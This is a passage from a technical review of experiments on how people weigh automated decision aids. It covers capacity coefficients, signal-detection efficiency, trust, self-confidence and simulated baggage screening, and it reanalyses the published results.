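F(t) is the share of responses that the operator has made by time t after the case appears. K(t), the natural logarithm of F(t), is called the cumulative reverse hazard function. It is negative and approaches 0 as F(t) approaches 100%.

Suppose that within 600 milliseconds a screener has answered 50% of the time without the aid and 60% of the time with it. The logarithms are −0.69 and −0.51, so C is 1.36. If the aided share were 40%, C would be 0.76. A value above 1 ("super capacity") means the aid speeds processing, and a value below 1 ("limited capacity") means it slows processing. At 1 ("unlimited capacity"), the aid makes no difference to speed. Despite its name, unlimited capacity is not an ideal, since a screener who never looked at the label would also score 1.

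The coefficient is unstable among the slowest responses. Shares of 98% unaided and 99% aided give a C of 2, although they differ by only one percentage point. Researchers therefore often summarize the whole curve in a standardized score, Cz, which is 0 when the aid makes no difference and negative when it slows people down.

### Sorting shapes with a good aid and a useless one

Zhang and colleagues, in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), asked 36 students to sort shapes into circles and ellipses as quickly and accurately as possible. Of the four shapes, the roundest and the most elongated were easy to sort, and the two in between were difficult. Each student did three sessions of 400 trials: one without an aid, one with an aid that was 82% reliable, and one with an aid that was 50% reliable. Each aid was a different avatar, which appeared above the shape with a suggested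 answer.

The 50% aid was no better than a coin toss, and students seem to have mostly ignored it. Their accuracy didn't differ detectably between trials on which the 50% aid was right and trials on which it was wrong, though it did with the 82% aid.

The benefit was tiny, though. Students were about 1 percentage point more accurate with the 82% aid than alone on the difficult shapes (95% interval −0.4 to 3), and 0.7 points less accurate with it on the easy ones (−2 to 0.9). How much the aid could have helped depends on how accurate they were alone. Someone who sorts 84% of the difficult shapes correctly could reach about 89% by using this aid perfectly, but someone who sorts 95% correctly could gain only 1 or 2 points.

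The aids didn't save time either. Students were slower with the 50% aid than without one, and their speed with the 82% aid didn't differ clearly from their speed in either of those conditions. With the 82% aid, correct answers took 77 milliseconds longer on difficult shapes when the advice was wrong than when it was right, and 50 milliseconds longer on easy ones. *Automated decision aids* reports a similar slowdown in a simulated air traffic control task, where people who correctly resisted wrong advice took longer than they did on matched trials without an aid.

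The capacity scores were higher on difficult shapes than on easy ones (p < 0.001), which Zhang and colleagues describe as a benefit of aids in difficult tasks. But no average score was reliably above 0, and the only ones reliably below 0 were for easy shapes with wrong advice (−1.10 with the 82% aid and −1.87 with the 50% aid). So the difference is probably due more to aids slowing people down on easy shapes than to aids speeding them up on difficult ones. The curves suggested super capacity between 500 and 750 milliseconds, but this is based on visual inspection.

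When the team split the trials by whether the advice was right, accuracy was higher with the 50% aid than with the 82% aid (p = 0.004). This comparison gives equal weight to trials with right and wrong advice, although the 82% aid was wrong on only 18% of trials. The result shows that people are more vulnerable to the errors of an aid they trust, not that they would do better overall with the 50% aid.

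### Excluding people who followed wrong advice

The results above come from 32 of the 36 students. Zhang and colleagues excluded the other four, who were right less than half the time on difficult shapes when the 82% aid was wrong, and took their low accuracy as a sign that they weren't actively engaged in the task.

The optimal cutoffs suggest another explanation. An operator with a d′ of 1 on the difficult shapes should rarely overrule the 82% aid, so one who used it ideally would be right only about 15% of the time when the aid was wrong. With a d′ of 2, an operator who used it ideally would be right about 60% of the time. Anyone who used the aid ideally but had a d′ below about 1.74, or 81% correct without the aid, would have failed the test of engagement.

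The four excluded students may have just been copying the avatar. But excluding the people who follow an aid most is awkward in a study of how people use aids, because it shrinks the measured difference between right and wrong advice and could leave out some of the best users. The rule also relies on few trials. If half of each session was difficult, each student saw about 36 difficult shapes with wrong advice from the better aid. A fairer rule would test engagement in the unaided session, where following the aid can't be mistaken for inattention.

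### Mixing the two aids

In a second experiment, 36 other students sorted the same shapes, but trials with the 82% aid, the 50% aid and no aid came in random order. This time the analysis included all the participants.

The benefit of the better aid was clearer than before. On difficult shapes, students were more accurate with the 82% aid than alone or with the 50% aid (p < 0.001 for both), but accuracy on easy shapes didn't differ among the three conditions. Students were again fastest without an aid. Their capacity scores were close to 0 when the advice was right and below 0 when it was wrong. Scores were higher with the 82% aid than with the 50% aid (p = 0.026), but difficulty no longer had a detectable effect on them.

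Zhang and colleagues conclude that mixing the aids removed the effect of reliability on speed and accuracy. This contradicts their overall comparisons, in which students answered faster and more accurately with the 82% aid than with the 50% aid. The conclusion makes more sense for trials on which the two aids gave equally good advice, since the team reported no remaining effect of reliability on either measure when they analyzed right and wrong advice separately. Students may have given both aids about the same weight and done better with the 82% aid only because it was right more often.

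The operator with a fixed shift behaves this way. In the first experiment, students used one aid for a whole session and seemed to discount the useless one. So people may be able to adjust to an aid's reliability, but only after seeing enough of that aid by itself. The two experiments are harder to compare because only the first excluded the people who followed the aid most.

### Rare signals and slower answers

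*Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs* (Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett, 2021) tested whether a better display would help people use an aid. Participants decided whether a factory had the right amount of raw material, shown as a vertical bar, and were told to accept short bars and reject long ones. The aid was 95% reliable and turned part of the display green for "short" or red for "long". Some displays had a horizontal line halfway between the average short bar and the average long bar, which is the ideal cutoff when short and long bars are equally common. The analysis covered 56 participants and compared four displays: the bar alone, the bar with the line, the bar with the aid, and the bar with both.

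Long bars made up half of the trials for one group and a tenth for the other. The table averages the results for easy and difficult trials.

| Display | Response time, long bars 50% | d′, long bars 50% | Response time, long bars 10% | d′, long bars 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar alone | 0.72 s | 1.74 | 0.43 s | 1.92 |
| Bar and line | 0.69 s | 1.80 | 0.48 s | 2.27 |
| Bar and aid | 0.81 s | 1.98 | 0.50 s | 2.13 |
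| Bar, line and aid | 0.77 s | 2.16 | 0.49 s | 2.33 |

Sensitivity improved with support, but responses became slower. The evidence for higher sensitivity than with the bar alone was strong for the line and aid together (a Bayes factor of 68) but weak for the aid without the line (1.4). Capacity was at or below the unaided baseline, and the line made no clear difference to it. A related measure that combines speed with accuracy was also below the baseline when both lengths were equally common, so Kneeland and colleagues concluded that the gain in accuracy may not outweigh the lost time. That conclusion depends on how the measure weighs speed against accuracy. A factory that loses a day's production to each mistake, for example, would accept a delay of a tenth of a second in exchange for better accuracy.

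The results for the rare long bars show how little participants used the aid. By the counts of hits and misses, they missed 65% of these bars without the aid and 55% with it, although the aid itself missed only about 5%. Participants also adjusted too little to the rarity of long bars. Without the aid, their average cutoff was 0.54, while the best cutoff for their d′ was about 1.14 if both kinds of error are equally bad. They shifted their cutoff about half as far as they should have, much as participants in the 2017 experiments did in response to an aid's label.

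Timing, as well as bad weighting, contributed to the missed bars. The aid's colour appeared after a random delay averaging 676 milliseconds, but participants in the group with rare long bars took only about 500 milliseconds to respond, so they must often have answered before they saw any advice. They had also practised for 800 trials without the aid and none with it, which favours the unaided baseline. Among participants who began with the difficult trials, capacity was much better with the second pair of displays than with the first, so inexperience may have caused some of the slowing.

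The experiment was meant to vary task difficulty, but it provides almost no evidence about the effects of difficulty. The bar lengths overlapped more on difficult trials, but unaided d′ was nearly the same as on easy ones (1.71 against 1.77 when long bars were common, and 1.96 against 1.88 when they were rare). It is therefore unsurprising that difficulty had no effect on capacity. The capacity scores also need some caution, because the averages for one set of conditions are positive in the manuscript's appendix, but the text describes those conditions as showing no benefit or a loss.

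### Two meanings of efficiency

The accuracy results are fairly consistent with the sensitivity studies. In both of Zhang's experiments, the better aid helped more on difficult shapes than on easy ones, which supports the claim about gain. This support is limited because the experiments measured accuracy as percent correct, and students may have had little room to improve on easy shapes.

The two kinds of study seem to conflict on efficiency because they measure different things. *Leaving money on the table* found that people use aids less efficiently on harder tasks, while Zhang's first experiment found higher capacity on harder tasks. Capacity compares aided operators with themselves working alone, not with an optimum, so it resembles gain measured in time. The next table shows how three hypothetical screeners with a d′ of 2 would score with the 93% aid.

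| Screener | Capacity | Aided d′ as a share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the label | 1 | 62% |
| Copies the label at once | Above 1 | 91% |
| Combines label and image perfectly but takes longer | Below 1 | 100% |

The screener who makes the best decisions has the lowest capacity score. A harder task can therefore raise people's capacity scores while lowering the share of the optimum they reach, so the two findings about difficulty don't contradict each other. Showing that Zhang's students fell further short of the optimum on difficult shapes would take an analysis of their sensitivity.

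Response-time studies also disagree among themselves, which the difference in meaning can't explain. Yamani and McCarley found that an aid's diagnosis sped people up, while people in Kneeland's experiment slowed down. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a 2018 experiment by Yamani and McCarley found more efficient processing on the easier task, the opposite of their own result. The timing of the advice may be part of the reason. Zhang's students had to take in the avatar and the shape together, and Kneeland's participants could wait for a colour that hadn't appeared yet. In the 2017 sorting experiments, the aid's judgment appeared a second before the image, so reading it would have taken no time away from the decision.

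How a task is made difficult may also matter. In a conference talk, Zhang and Yang (2026) described an experiment in which they made a task harder either by varying the items within each category more or by making the two categories more alike. An accurate aid produced super capacity except when the items varied little, and an inaccurate aid produced limited capacity however the task was made difficult. Doubling the spread of the evidence and halving the distance between the categories both cut d′ in half, so two tasks can be equally difficult by that measure and still differ in how much time an aid saves. They also reported that 12 physicians who diagnosed osteoporosis from medical images had unlimited capacity when given an AI's probability estimates. This means the estimates neither sped up nor slowed down their processing, but it doesn't show whether their diagnoses improved.

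## Why operators give the aid too little weight

Bartlett and McCarley's 2017 data fit two models equally well. In one, people move their cutoffs after the aid's answer, but not far enough. In the other, they follow the aid on some trials and ignore it on the rest. Researchers have since tried to tell these habits apart by fitting models to people's choices. To explain these habits, others have asked people how far they trust an aid, how often they think it is right and how hard they find the task.

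### Moving the cutoff or copying the aid

Tikhomirov, Bartlett, Duncan-Reid and McCarley ran two experiments to address the tie, published in 2023 as *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection*. Participants saw numerical readings and judged whether they came from a signal or from noise. As an invented example, if readings average 45 for noise and 55 for a signal, with a standard deviation of 10, the task has a d′ of 1, and a reading of 58 is decent evidence for a signal but far from proof.

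One group of participants had an easier version of the task than the other. The two versions differed in their mean readings according to the published article, but in the standard deviation of the readings according to the 2022 preprint. Either change makes the task harder in the sense used here. Numbers also have an advantage over speckled images because participants don't have to search or squint, and most of the difficulty comes from overlap in the readings, which the experimenters control.

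The team fitted three models. The first was the contingent cutoff model. The second was a discrete deference model, in which the operator copies the aid on some trials regardless of the reading. The third was a mixture, in which the operator randomly picks one of these two strategies on each trial.

The next table shows how each habit would affect a screener using the 93% aid when half the bags hold knives. The first habit is the fixed shift of 0.647, the second is copying the aid on half of all bags, and the third is switching between those two with equal probability. Unaided d′ is 2 on the easy task and 1 on the hard one. The sizes of the habits are invented, so the table illustrates the models, not the team's fits.

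| Screener | Correct labels overruled, easy | Wrong labels accepted, easy | Correct labels overruled, hard | Wrong labels accepted, hard | Efficiency, easy | Efficiency, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the best cutoffs | 1% | 62% | 0.1% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Always shifts the cutoff by 0.647 | 5% | 36% | 13% | 56% | 91% | 68% |
| Copies the aid on half the bags | 8% | 58% | 15% | 65% | 75% | 60% |
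| Switches between those two habits | 6% | 47% | 14% | 61% | 82% | 64% |

Copying at random leads the screener to overrule more correct labels and accept more wrong ones than the fixed shift does, because the decision to copy does not depend on how clear the bag looks.

Under all three habits, efficiency is lower on the hard task and falls as the aid improves. The earlier calculations showed this for the fixed shift and for coin flips, which give the same results as copying the aid on half the bags. For switching, replacing the 85% aid with the 96% aid lowers efficiency from 87% to 76% on the easy task. Any of the three habits could therefore produce the pattern in *Leaving money on the table*, as long as people keep the habit at the same strength when conditions change.

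Telling the models apart requires looking at each label separately. On the easy task, among bags labelled "knife", a screener who only moves a cutoff has a d′ of 2. For the screener who copies half the time, d′ drops to 1.21, because half of the answers carry no information from the image. The screener who switches has a d′ of 1.59.

The mixture model fitted best, and Tikhomirov and colleagues concluded that operators are inefficient in more than one way. That would help explain why the 2017 participants fell 0.69 below the optimum, further than their small cutoff shifts can account for. With an unaided d′ of 2, the switching screener falls about 0.58 below the optimum, which is much closer to the participants' result than the fixed-shift screener's 0.30.

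Even so, the fit is stronger evidence that sluggish cutoffs don't fully explain the results than that people literally copy the aid. The mixture model includes the other two models as special cases, so it always fits the data at least as well, and its advantage counts only to the extent that it remains after a penalty for the extra flexibility. Other processes can also produce the same effect as copying. A cutoff that varied from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 0.76, in addition to any variation that occurs without the aid, would also lower d′ within each label from 2 to 1.59. Looking less carefully at the evidence once the aid has answered would do the same.

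Kneeland and Houpt (2021) offer some independent support for the idea that people switch. In their conference talk *Do people use all information*, they reported a regression analysis suggesting that participants used both the aid and the signal over the course of the trials. They suggest that people may alternate between the two, which could be a reasonable way to use an imperfect aid under time pressure.

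People's use of advice within a trial looks different in models that include response times. In *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* (Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, 2021), 24 people each made 2,400 decisions about whether aircraft would come too close to one another, either alone or with a 90% reliable aid. In the model that fitted their choices, advice held back the opposite answer but did not push people towards the advised one, so they still had to gather evidence from the display before responding. Someone who decides this way never quite copies the aid, however reliable it is.

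However, the later work in *Automated decision aids* found that advice from a 95% reliable aid did directly influence participants' answers, and more strongly in those who reported more trust in the aid. How much advice directly influences answers therefore seems to depend on both the aid's reliability and the operator's trust in it.

### What an operator would have to believe

Efficiency falls further with better aids and on harder tasks. Distrust, the obvious explanation for disuse, does not by itself explain this pattern, because it could lower efficiency by about the same amount in all conditions.

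The formula for the best cutoff gives a way to check. An operator who uses it sensibly, but with mistaken beliefs, shifts the cutoff by

ln[R / (1 − R)] / d′

where R is the reliability that the operator believes the aid has and d′ is the operator's belief about their own sensitivity. To arrive at a shift of 0.647 with the 93% aid, a screener with a d′ of 2 would have to think that the aid was only about 78% reliable. Alternatively, the screener could know the aid's reliability but believe that their own d′ was 4, which would make them right 98% of the time instead of 84%.

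The table shows the efficiency that four sets of beliefs would produce. The easy task again has a d′ of 2 and the hard one a d′ of 1. The screener judges their own ability correctly in the first two rows and the aid correctly in the third.

| Screener's belief | Easy, 85% aid | Easy, 93% aid | Easy, 96% aid | Hard, 93% aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates each aid too low (85% as 70%, 93% as 78%, 96% as 83%) | 94% | 91% | 89% | 91% |
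| Thinks every aid is 78% reliable | 99% | 91% | 84% | 91% |
| Thinks their own d′ is 2 on both tasks | 100% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Thinks every aid is 78% reliable and their own d′ is always 2 | 99% | 91% | 84% | 68% |

The screener in the first row is an ordinary sceptic, who discounts every aid by the same proportion. This predicts general disuse, with a mild decline as aids improve and no effect of difficulty. The decline with reliability is steeper when screeners fail to notice that one aid is better than another, and the decline with difficulty appears when they fail to notice their own weakness. Only the last screener shows both effects at full strength, behaving exactly like the operator with the fixed shift.

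Operators who know how accurate an aid is may still give it too little weight. Guo and colleagues (2024) separate people who misjudge the probability that an AI is correct from people who judge that probability correctly but apply the wrong rule when deciding whether to follow the AI. A published accuracy figure could help the first group, who may simply lack information, but it wouldn't help the second.

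The 2017 participants, who knew the aid's reliability and got feedback on every trial, look more like the second group. They may not have known that they should overrule a 93% reliable aid only when their own evidence favors the opposite answer by at least 13 to 1. People told that an aid is 93% reliable can easily start trying to spot the 7% of cases it gets wrong, much as probability matchers in guessing games keep betting on the rarer light.

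### Reliability estimates and conspicuous errors

Outside the laboratory, operators often have to estimate an aid's reliability themselves. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) divides this into two abilities, sensitivity and calibration, and examines both as people's exposure to a system and the salience of its errors vary. Sensitivity means that people give higher estimates for more reliable aids (it is unrelated to d′), and calibration means that their estimates are close to the aid's true reliability.

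The first two rows of the table show how poor calibration and a lack of sensitivity affect performance differently. A screener who rates an 85% aid at 70% and a 96% aid at 83% is sensitive to reliability but badly calibrated, and loses a fairly constant share of performance. A screener who rates every aid at 78% has no sensitivity, and loses more as aids get better. In Schuler's pooled results, blind compliance rose with the accuracy of an aid's alarms, which suggests that most people are more like the first screener than the second.

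Exposure to an aid should matter most when the aid is very accurate, because its errors are rare. Over 100 cases, an aid that is 96% accurate makes 4 errors on average and one that is 93% accurate makes 7, but either could easily make 5. An operator who judges from experience alone may need several hundred cases with feedback to tell the two aids apart, and should use noticeably different cutoffs with them.

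People also seem to give some of an aid's errors more weight than others. In *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids* (2006), Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson gave participants an aid for a target detection task. In their first study, the aid missed targets only on easy trials for one group and only on difficult trials for the other. Participants who saw it fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials, and performed worse overall. In a second study, errors on easy trials did similar harm whether they were misses or false alarms.

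An aid's failures on easy trials are an unreliable guide to its performance on difficult ones when the aid works differently from a person. In the first study, the participants' inference was backwards, since the aid that failed on easy trials was the one that made no misses on difficult ones. Their reasoning is understandable, because most screeners would doubt a colleague's opinion of a cluttered bag if that colleague had overlooked a carving knife in plain view.

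This finding explains why people underuse an aid on hard cases when those cases are mixed with easy ones and the aid gets some of the easy ones wrong. It doesn't explain why a group that sees only hard cases would be less efficient than a group that sees only easy ones, and if anything it predicts the opposite.

An aid's error can be called glaring if the operator's own evidence favours the right answer by at least 10 to 1. If the operator's errors are independent of the aid's, 44% of the aid's errors would be glaring to an operator with a d′ of 2, but only 4% would be to an operator with a d′ of 1, whose evidence is rarely that clear. People on the hard task would therefore rarely see the aid make a glaring error, and should trust it more. Feedback after each trial would weaken this difference by revealing every error, but wouldn't reverse it.

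The effect of better aids is less clear. A more reliable aid makes fewer errors of every kind, so people would trust it more if they simply counted its embarrassing errors. For efficiency to fall, the few remaining errors would have to do lasting damage to trust. For instance, trust might drop sharply after one bad miss and recover only slowly, so that an aid with 4 errors in 100 cases ended up with nearly the same reputation as one with 15. Madhavan and colleagues compared where errors fell and didn't test that possibility.

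### Self-confidence and perceived difficulty

Operators who trust an aid may still overrule it because they trust themselves more. Sieck and Arkes (2005) tested this idea in three experiments, reported in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*. Participants used five facts about a prospective juror to decide whether that person favoured physician-assisted suicide, and they could consult a statistical equation that was right 77% of the time. As the paper's title indicates, Sieck and Arkes regard overconfidence as one cause of people's neglect of such equations, and as hard to correct.

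General overconfidence, like general distrust, would lower efficiency on every task. Overconfidence can explain the effect of difficulty only if people's confidence falls too little as the task gets harder, as in the third row of the beliefs table. Similarly, studies of quiz questions have often found that people are most overconfident on the hardest questions, although part of that pattern may come from how researchers score confidence.

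Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, offers more direct evidence. In the first of three experiments, people managed a simulated warehouse while doing a second task, under either a lower or a higher workload. Those who trusted the automation more than they trusted themselves used it more. The higher workload made the task harder but did not increase use. The explanation requires that self-confidence not fall as the task gets harder, and it did not fall here.

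Patton's second experiment had people detect hostile ships at four levels of difficulty. Their use of the automation differed between the easiest and hardest levels, so people do respond to difficulty if the difference is large enough to notice. In the third experiment, with the same task, use depended on how demanding people found the work and on how the gap between their trust and their self-confidence changed. *Perceptions of Difficulty in an Automation-Supported Task* (2025) is based on the same suspicion, that people choose badly when to use automation because they misjudge how hard the task is.

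These studies concern a slightly different decision, however. Patton's participants chose whether to use automation, whereas a baggage screener sees the label on every bag and only decides how much weight to give it. According to Patton, earlier research suggested that difficulty and accuracy influence people when the automation is always present but have little effect on the decision to use it. A screener might therefore react to difficulty more readily than the warehouse managers did, but would also have to adjust by the right amount.

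Trust ratings are also limited as an explanation of how much people depend on an aid. Patton reviewed studies that measured both trust, which is an attitude, and dependence, which is a behavior, and concluded that the two are too weakly related for one to stand in for the other. Patton also cites Sheridan's 1989 suggestion that people come to trust the things they depend on because they want to. Trust and direct use of advice were linked in *Automated decision aids*, but either could have caused the other.

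Of these explanations, confidence that doesn't track the task's difficulty best fits the difficulty effect, and trust that doesn't keep up with the aid's reliability best fits the reliability effect. No study has yet shown that people who misjudge difficulty or reliability also fall furthest short of the optimum. Showing this would require measuring each person's beliefs and cutoffs at more than one level of difficulty.

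### Relying more on hard tasks, but not enough

Some evidence seems to contradict the whole account. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) told participants how accurate an algorithm was and gave them training and summary feedback on their own performance. Participants who could compare the algorithm's accuracy with their own ignored the algorithm when the task was easier and relied on it when the task was harder. The students in Zhang's study also gave an aid more weight when judging difficult shapes.

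But people can rely more on an aid when the task gets harder and still not rely on it enough. If the fixed-shift screener raises the shift from 0.647 to 1 on the hard task, efficiency with the 93% aid is 83%. That is higher than the 68% with an unchanged shift, but still below the 91% on the easy task.

Some apparent increases in dependence don't involve any change of strategy. In the first table of this section, the screener who always shifts by 0.647 accepts 36% of the aid's wrong labels on the easy task and 56% on the hard one. An experimenter who measured dependence by counting accepted errors would conclude that difficulty had made this screener more dependent. The best user's acceptance rate rises from 62% to 98%.

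The gap can be very wide when some cases are much harder than others. *Is it auto or manual?* describes two experiments in which people judged the direction of moving dots and knew that an algorithm's recommendations were right 70% of the time. Without the algorithm, they were right on about 95% of the easier trials and 55% of the harder ones. In the first experiment, they could choose whether to ask for a recommendation.

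With those figures, the best shift is 0.26 on an easier trial and 3.37 on a harder one, so an ideal user would nearly ignore the algorithm on easier trials and nearly always obey it on harder ones. Someone who never asks for advice on easier trials, but asks on half of the harder ones and follows it every time, would show a strong preference for advice when the task is hard. They would still score about 62% on the harder trials, compared with 70% if they asked every time.

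When an experiment mixes easy and hard trials in one session, participants can also compare them and see when help is worth having. Participants in *Leaving money on the table* and in Tikhomirov's experiments couldn't make this comparison because each worked at only one level of difficulty. Someone who has seen only hard cases may not realize how much less accurate their own judgment is on them than on easy ones. If this is why people give the aid too little weight, mixing easy and hard cases should make their cutoffs respond more strongly to difficulty, even with the same aid and the same average accuracy.

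## Simulated baggage screening and face matching

Most of the experiments described so far tested students on dots, shapes or numbers. Packed suitcases are messier to judge, and professional screeners have far more practice than students. Experiments with realistic images, some of them with certified airport screeners, have mostly found that people still get much less benefit from a good aid than they could. The evidence on task difficulty is more limited, because few of these experiments varied difficulty, and the main baggage study that did had no group doing the hard task without an aid.

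### Searching bags for knives

Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley applied the benchmarks from the 2017 sorting experiments to baggage screening in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*. Participants judged whether coloured X-ray images of bags contained a knife, both alone and with a 93% reliable aid that displayed its answer as text. Three experiments varied when the aid's answer appeared relative to the image, how certain participants could be about the target, and how many bags contained a knife.

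Performance was similar in all three and came closest to the coin flip strategy, the least efficient benchmark. Participants who sorted dots had come closest to probability matching. A screener with an unaided d′ of 2 would make 114 errors per 1,000 bags using the coin flip strategy and 76 using probability matching, while the aid alone would make 70.

Boskemper and colleagues measured both gain and efficiency but didn't vary how hard the knives were to find. So it isn't clear whether people were less efficient because the bags were more realistic than the dots or because they were harder. In Enright's experiments, people working alone averaged a d′ of 1.49 when they searched X-ray images for knives. The fixed-shift screener would reach 91% of the optimum with a d′ of 2 but only 81% with a d′ of 1.49.

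### Missing a knife by not looking at it

In visual search, a screener can also miss a knife by stopping before reaching the small part of the bag that contains it. This kind of error is unlikely in the dot task because the orange and blue pixels covered the whole image, so any glance took in some of the evidence.

Suppose half of all bags contain a knife, and a screener finds 70% of the knives and never mistakes anything else for one. If an aid that is 93% accurate displays "knife" and the screener searches the bag and finds nothing, there is still an 80% chance that the bag contains a knife, even though the aid may seem obviously wrong. Finding nothing is only about 3.3 times as likely with a harmless bag as with a dangerous one, and it would have to be about 13 times as likely to justify overruling the aid.

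The best policy for this screener is the no/no strategy, which stops every bag that either the screener or the aid flags. It produces about 46 errors per 1,000 bags, compared with 150 for a screener who acts only on knives they can see. To follow it, the screener has to keep stopping bags in which they can see nothing wrong, which is probably harder than accepting an aid's answer about the colour of dots.

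The aid's answer may also change how long people search. If the aid reports no knife, a screener might stop searching sooner and miss a knife they would have found alone. The miss would then result from lower sensitivity rather than from weighting the aid's answer badly.

When an aid shows only a text label, the screener still has to find the knife. Many airport systems instead draw a red frame around the suspicious object, which should make it much harder to overlook.

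### Certified screeners and novices

In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues asked certified screeners and students to find guns and knives in greyscale images. Half of the images contained a weapon. Half of each group had an aid that they could switch off, set to flag the whole bag, or set to frame the suspicious object. Three of the 15 screeners with the aid never used it.

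The group averages show how unevenly the benefit fell:

| Group | d′ without the aid | d′ with the aid | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified screeners | 2.29 | 2.33 | 0.04 |
| Novices | 1.15 | 1.49 | 0.34 |

The published overall averages are 1.91 with the aid and 1.81 without it. But the unaided averages in the table come to 1.72, not 1.81, so the overall gain was probably closer to 0.2 than 0.1.

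Only the novices' gain was statistically significant. It was 0.30 larger than the professionals' gain (95% interval roughly −0.01 to 0.61), a difference that narrowly missed significance. Novices may therefore have gained much more than professionals, or hardly more at all. Difficulty differed only between people here and wasn't manipulated.

Chavaillaz and colleagues measured gain but not efficiency, yet their results show underuse without any calculation of an optimum. Their aid was 75% reliable overall, but all of its errors were false alarms or frames around the wrong object, so every "no target" message was correct. Participants knew only that the aid sometimes failed. Novices wrongly rejected 12% of the "no target" messages, and screeners 4%.

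Working alone, novices cleared about 89% of harmless bags and screeners about 94%, judging from their average d′ and cutoffs. With the aid, novices accepted 88% of its "no target" messages and screeners 96%. Although these messages were always correct, they seem to have had almost no effect on what either group did.

Screeners agreed with 76% of the aid's alarms and novices with 58%, even though screeners gained less from the aid. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that experts are better at judging an aid's reliability. A simpler explanation is that experts recognize more of the threats themselves. If false alarms and wrongly placed frames were equally common, screeners who never looked at the aid would still have agreed with about 62% of its alarms, and novices with about 41%. By that estimate, the alarms raised agreement by a similar amount in both groups.

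### Bombs inside laptops and kettles

In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) varied task difficulty for professional screeners. Many airports make passengers take laptops out of their bags because other objects in the bag can hide what is inside the laptop. Leaving laptops in speeds up queues but makes the X-ray images harder to read. European rules allow it if the machine has a good enough explosives detector, which marks suspicious areas on the screen.

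The study randomly assigned 100 certified screeners at an international airport to three groups and analysed data from 98 of them. The first group saw images of electronic devices in separate trays and had no aid. The second saw the same kind of images with the aid, and the third had the aid but saw the devices inside packed bags. Half the devices were laptops, and the rest were everyday objects such as kettles and speakerphones. Of the 384 test images, 16 contained a bomb built into a device, and another 32 contained a gun or a knife.

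The aid looked only for bombs. It framed 12 of the 16 bombs and gave 34 false alarms, so it was right on 90% of images. An aid that never gave an alarm would have been right on 96%. The aid's hit rate of 75% and false alarm rate of 9% correspond to a d′ of about 2, compared with almost 3 for the 93% aid in the knife searches. Screeners knew the aid's hit and false alarm rates and practised on 56 images with feedback.

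The first two rows of the next table are results from the study. The rest are calculations from its average response rates, so they are approximate.

| | Devices in trays | Devices inside bags |
|---|---|---|
| Framed bombs that screeners reported | 58% | 46% |
| Unframed bombs that screeners reported | 40% | 18% |
| All bombs reported | 54% | 39% |
| Harmless images reported | 9% | 4% |
| Aided d′ for bombs | 1.4 | 1.5 |

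Both groups found fewer bombs than the aid did. They dismissed 42% of the correct alarms in trays and 54% in bags, although a red frame showed them where to look. Bombs built into electronics are hard to recognize even when people look directly at them. Some participants may have glanced at the frame too briefly, but failing to look in the right place can hardly explain so many dismissals.

Huegli and colleagues concluded that the aid helps when the task is easy and that screeners ignore more of its alarms when the task is hard. Screeners did ignore more alarms when the task was hard, but the table suggests a different explanation. Those who saw devices inside bags called fewer images suspicious, including harmless ones, but were about as sensitive to bombs as the other group. The fall in hits therefore seems to come mostly from screeners needing more evidence before they called an image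 suspicious.

Screeners may have used the aid more when devices were inside bags than when they were in trays. They reported framed bombs more often than unframed ones, by 28 percentage points in bags and 18 points in trays. This is weak evidence, because the framed and unframed bombs were different and some may have been easier to see. It does fit other experiments, in which people relied more on an aid when a task was hard, but still less than they should have.

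Measuring how much the aid helped is a bigger problem, because no unaided group saw bombs inside bags. We therefore don't know how many of those bombs screeners would have found alone. The claim that the aid helped only with trays rests on comparing aided screeners on the hard task with unaided screeners on the easy one. The aid could have helped more with bags than with trays and still produced these results. For the same reason, the study doesn't establish how much harder the bags were in terms of unaided d′, and screeners found knives slightly more often inside bags than in trays.

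Even for trays, it isn't certain that sensitivity rose. The aid increased the share of bombs found but also nearly doubled the false-alarm rate, from about 5%. With a false-alarm rate of about 5%, unaided screeners would have matched the d′ of aided screeners by finding about 40% of the bombs. The study tested hits and false alarms separately and didn't measure efficiency against an optimum, though aided screeners clearly did worse than the aid alone.

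### Letting the aid decide

Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag with an alarm straight to a manual search or a test for traces of explosives, rather than letting the screener decide whether to clear it. Screeners would still inspect the other images. The study didn't test this procedure, but its response rates can be used to estimate how well the procedure would work, assuming screeners inspected the other images as carefully as before.

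| | Devices in trays | Devices inside bags |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs found, screener decides on alarms | 54% | 39% |
| Bombs found, every alarm leads to a search | 85% | 80% |
| Harmless images stopped, screener decides on alarms | 9% | 4% |
| Harmless images stopped, every alarm leads to a search | 18% | 13% |

The extra searches come with an improvement in sensitivity, from a d′ of about 1.5 to almost 2. I think the recommendation is sound for bombs, because a miss is much worse than an unnecessary search, but it would be harder to justify for an aid that detects nail scissors.

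An aid can also take over the opposite decision, clearing bags without the operator. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) tested a system for subway stations, and in one version the aid hid every image it judged safe and left the operator to check the alarms. This saves far more work, because most bags are harmless, but the operator can't catch anything the aid misses. With 30 forbidden items in 100 bags, a 70% reliable aid would miss 9 of them and a 90% reliable aid would miss 3.

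Participants seem to have understood the risk. Those with the 70% aid called the arrangement unacceptable in interviews, while those with the 90% aid rated it above the alternatives. Of those ratings, only the perceived reliability of the 90% aid differed significantly between the alarm designs.

### Alarm design and reliability in the subway

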